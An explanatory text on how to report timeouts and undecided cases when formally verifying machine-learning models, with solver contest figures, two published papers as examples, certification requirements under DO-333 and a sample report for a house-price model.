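The same number of seconds can mean different amounts of computation. KIT (2026), the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports the winning results from a contest for programs that solve logical formulas:

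| Hardware | Time limit per formula | Total processor time allowed | Formulas solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 core | 5,000 s | 5,000 s | 276 |
| 32 cores | 1,000 s | 32,000 s | 300 |
| 800 cores | 200 s | 160,000 s | 301 |

The shortest time limit allowed 32 times as much computation as the longest, but its results were hardly better than those in the middle row. Even total processor time is therefore only a rough guide to what a run could have achieved.

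Reports also differ in how they measure time. The verification competition measures elapsed time but subtracts each tool's startup time, which in 2026 ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. Otherwise, the slowest tool to start, ACT, would have spent more than half of a 20-second limit starting up. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* sets a limit of 900 seconds of processor time on four cores. A program that keeps all four cores busy reaches that limit after 225 seconds of elapsed time. An engineer who copies "900 seconds" into a tool that measures elapsed time therefore allows up to four times as much computation.

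A report of a timeout should give the verifier's settings along with the time limit. König ran every verifier with its default settings, as a practitioner probably would, but developers in the competition can tune theirs to the published problem sets. A tool may therefore time out for an engineer on a problem that it solves easily in the competition. Checking the answers also takes time. KIT entered a second version of its solver that checks its own proofs as it runs, and this version performed much worse overall but gave far more trustworthy results. The report should say whether proof checking was on, because it may have caused some of the timeouts.

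An engineer comparing two models needs to run both on the same machine with the same time limit, fixed before the results come in. Rerunning only the disappointing model with a longer limit can easily lead to a wrong ranking, even though it can't produce a false proof.

### Two published examples

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) exclude timeouts from their results but report almost everything a reader needs to add them back. They look for *circuits*, small parts of a network that reproduce the whole network's behavior on some task. A common way to find a circuit is to test candidates on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to check whether circuits found this way still match the full network when the inputs change slightly.

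They allowed each query 45 seconds of branch-and-bound time, recorded unfinished queries as "unknown", and calculated the share of robust circuits from the decided cases only. But they also give the timeout rate for each set of images, between 1 and 5 percent, and the number of cases. A reader can combine these to recover the range:

| Images | Cases | Timed out | Published share robust | Range including timeouts |
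|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color photographs | 100 | 1 | 46.5% | 46% to 47% |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 1 | 19.2% | 19% to 20% |
| Traffic signs | 129 | 2 | 27.6% | 27.1% to 28.7% |
| Runways | 100 | 5 | 9.5% | 9% to 14% |

The paper's main claim is that circuits found with the verifier's help are robust in every decided case, while those found by sampling often aren't. Dropping the timeouts doesn't affect that conclusion, because even if every timed-out circuit had been robust, at most 47 percent of the sampled circuits would have been.

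Hadad and colleagues report timeouts less helpfully for a follow-up experiment, in which they varied how closely the circuit's output had to match the network's. For the runway images, they give only the average timeout rate over five settings, 8.6 percent. The published percentages and standard errors imply about 19 timeouts in 100 cases at the strictest setting and 2 at the loosest. The published share for the strictest setting is 32.1 percent, but it could be anywhere from 26 to 45 percent, depending on how the timed-out cases would have turned out. Timeout rates are most useful next to the figures they affect, which here would have taken one more column in the table.

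*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* is a good model for reporting the experimental setup. It lists the processor, operating system, memory limit, number of cores and version of each tool, so another researcher could repeat the runs. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, consists of 912 problems with known answers, so wrong answers can be counted as well as missing ones. On average, the eight tools answered 11 percent of the problems correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, so roughly one answer in five was wrong. A report that mentioned only the 86 percent without a correct or incorrect verdict would have omitted these wrong answers, which are more serious than missing ones.

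Its results also separate runs that reached the time limit from runs that ran out of memory. A longer limit might settle some of the timeouts, but a run that ran out of memory needs a larger machine or a different method. A longer limit also wouldn't help when the tool doesn't support an operation in the model, or when it gives up early because it has nothing left to try. If the engineer reports all of these as timeouts, the next person may spend a week of computing time on instances that no time limit would settle.

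### Reports for certification

Unlike a researcher, a regulator reads the report to decide what evidence the manufacturer may count. Collins Aerospace, which supplied the problems about aircraft parts, explains in the competition report that authorities will approve safety-critical aircraft functions only if they are verified with high-assurance methods. Under DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to the standard for aircraft software, the manufacturer is expected to justify that the analysis is sound and to state its assumptions. A solver that times out has given no verdict, so the timeout doesn't conflict with soundness, but it also provides no evidence that the requirement holds. The manufacturer has to cover the part left unverified in some other way.

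An engineer who expects timeouts should agree with the certifier before the run on the time limit, what evidence will cover the undecided part, and how large that part may be. If they agree on these afterwards, people may suspect that the engineer chose the rule to fit the result. The agreement should follow whichever documents apply. Besides DO-333, these may include the machine learning guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

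### A filled-in report

Verification of the house-price model proved 62 of its 100 cells safe and 9 violating, and left 29 undecided. A report could present this record as follows, with made-up version numbers and similar details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The predicted price is above 50,000. |
| Domain | Seven inputs, each between its smallest and largest value in the training data. This includes combinations that no real house has. The domain consists of 100 cells of equal volume. |
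| Model | House-price ensemble, version 2.4, with 100 trees of depth 3. The report includes a checksum of the model file. |
| Solver and settings | Z3, version 4.13, default settings, no independent proof checking. To allow for rounding, "safe" means above 50,001 and "violating" means below 49,999 throughout the cell. |
| Hardware | Desktop computer with 8 cores and 32 GB of memory, running one call at a time. |
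| Time limit | 60 seconds of elapsed time per call, including startup. The slowest call that finished took 4.6 seconds. |
| Proved safe | 62 cells |
| Proved violating | 9 cells |
| Undecided | 29 cells: 27 reached the time limit and 2 ran out of memory. |
| Measure | Share of the domain's volume. This is not the share of customers' houses. |
| Proved limits | The model violates the property on between 9 and 38 percent of the domain. |
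| Violating inputs | Nine saved, one from each violating cell. All nine reproduce on the server that will run the model. |
| Open cells | A file lists the limits of all 29 cells and the result of every call, so that another run can resume from there. |
| Statistical result | The model met the property on 300 random inputs from the undecided cells. The engineer fixed that number in advance. With 95 percent confidence, the violation rate is at most 9.3 percent of the domain. |
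| What not to conclude | The run does not show that the model is safe outside the nine violating cells, or how often it fails on customers' houses. |

The time limit entry includes the slowest finished call so that the next person can judge whether a longer limit is worth trying.

The statistical result has its own row because people tend to quote the most favorable number. If "at most 9.3 percent" appeared unlabeled beside "between 9 and 38 percent", people writing summaries would soon quote the smaller figure instead of the proved limit and omit its confidence level.

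Some readers will see only one sentence, so the engineer should write it personally. For example, the engineer could write, "The solver proved 62 percent of the domain safe and 9 percent violating, and left 29 percent undecided with a limit of 60 seconds per call." Leaving out the undecided cells would raise the reported safe share from 62 to 87 percent.

A reader can start judging a report by adding up the counts. If the safe and violating instances total fewer than the engineer set out to check, the rest are undecided, whether or not the report mentions them. If the report gives only percentages and they add up to exactly 100, the reader should ask how many instances the engineer started with.
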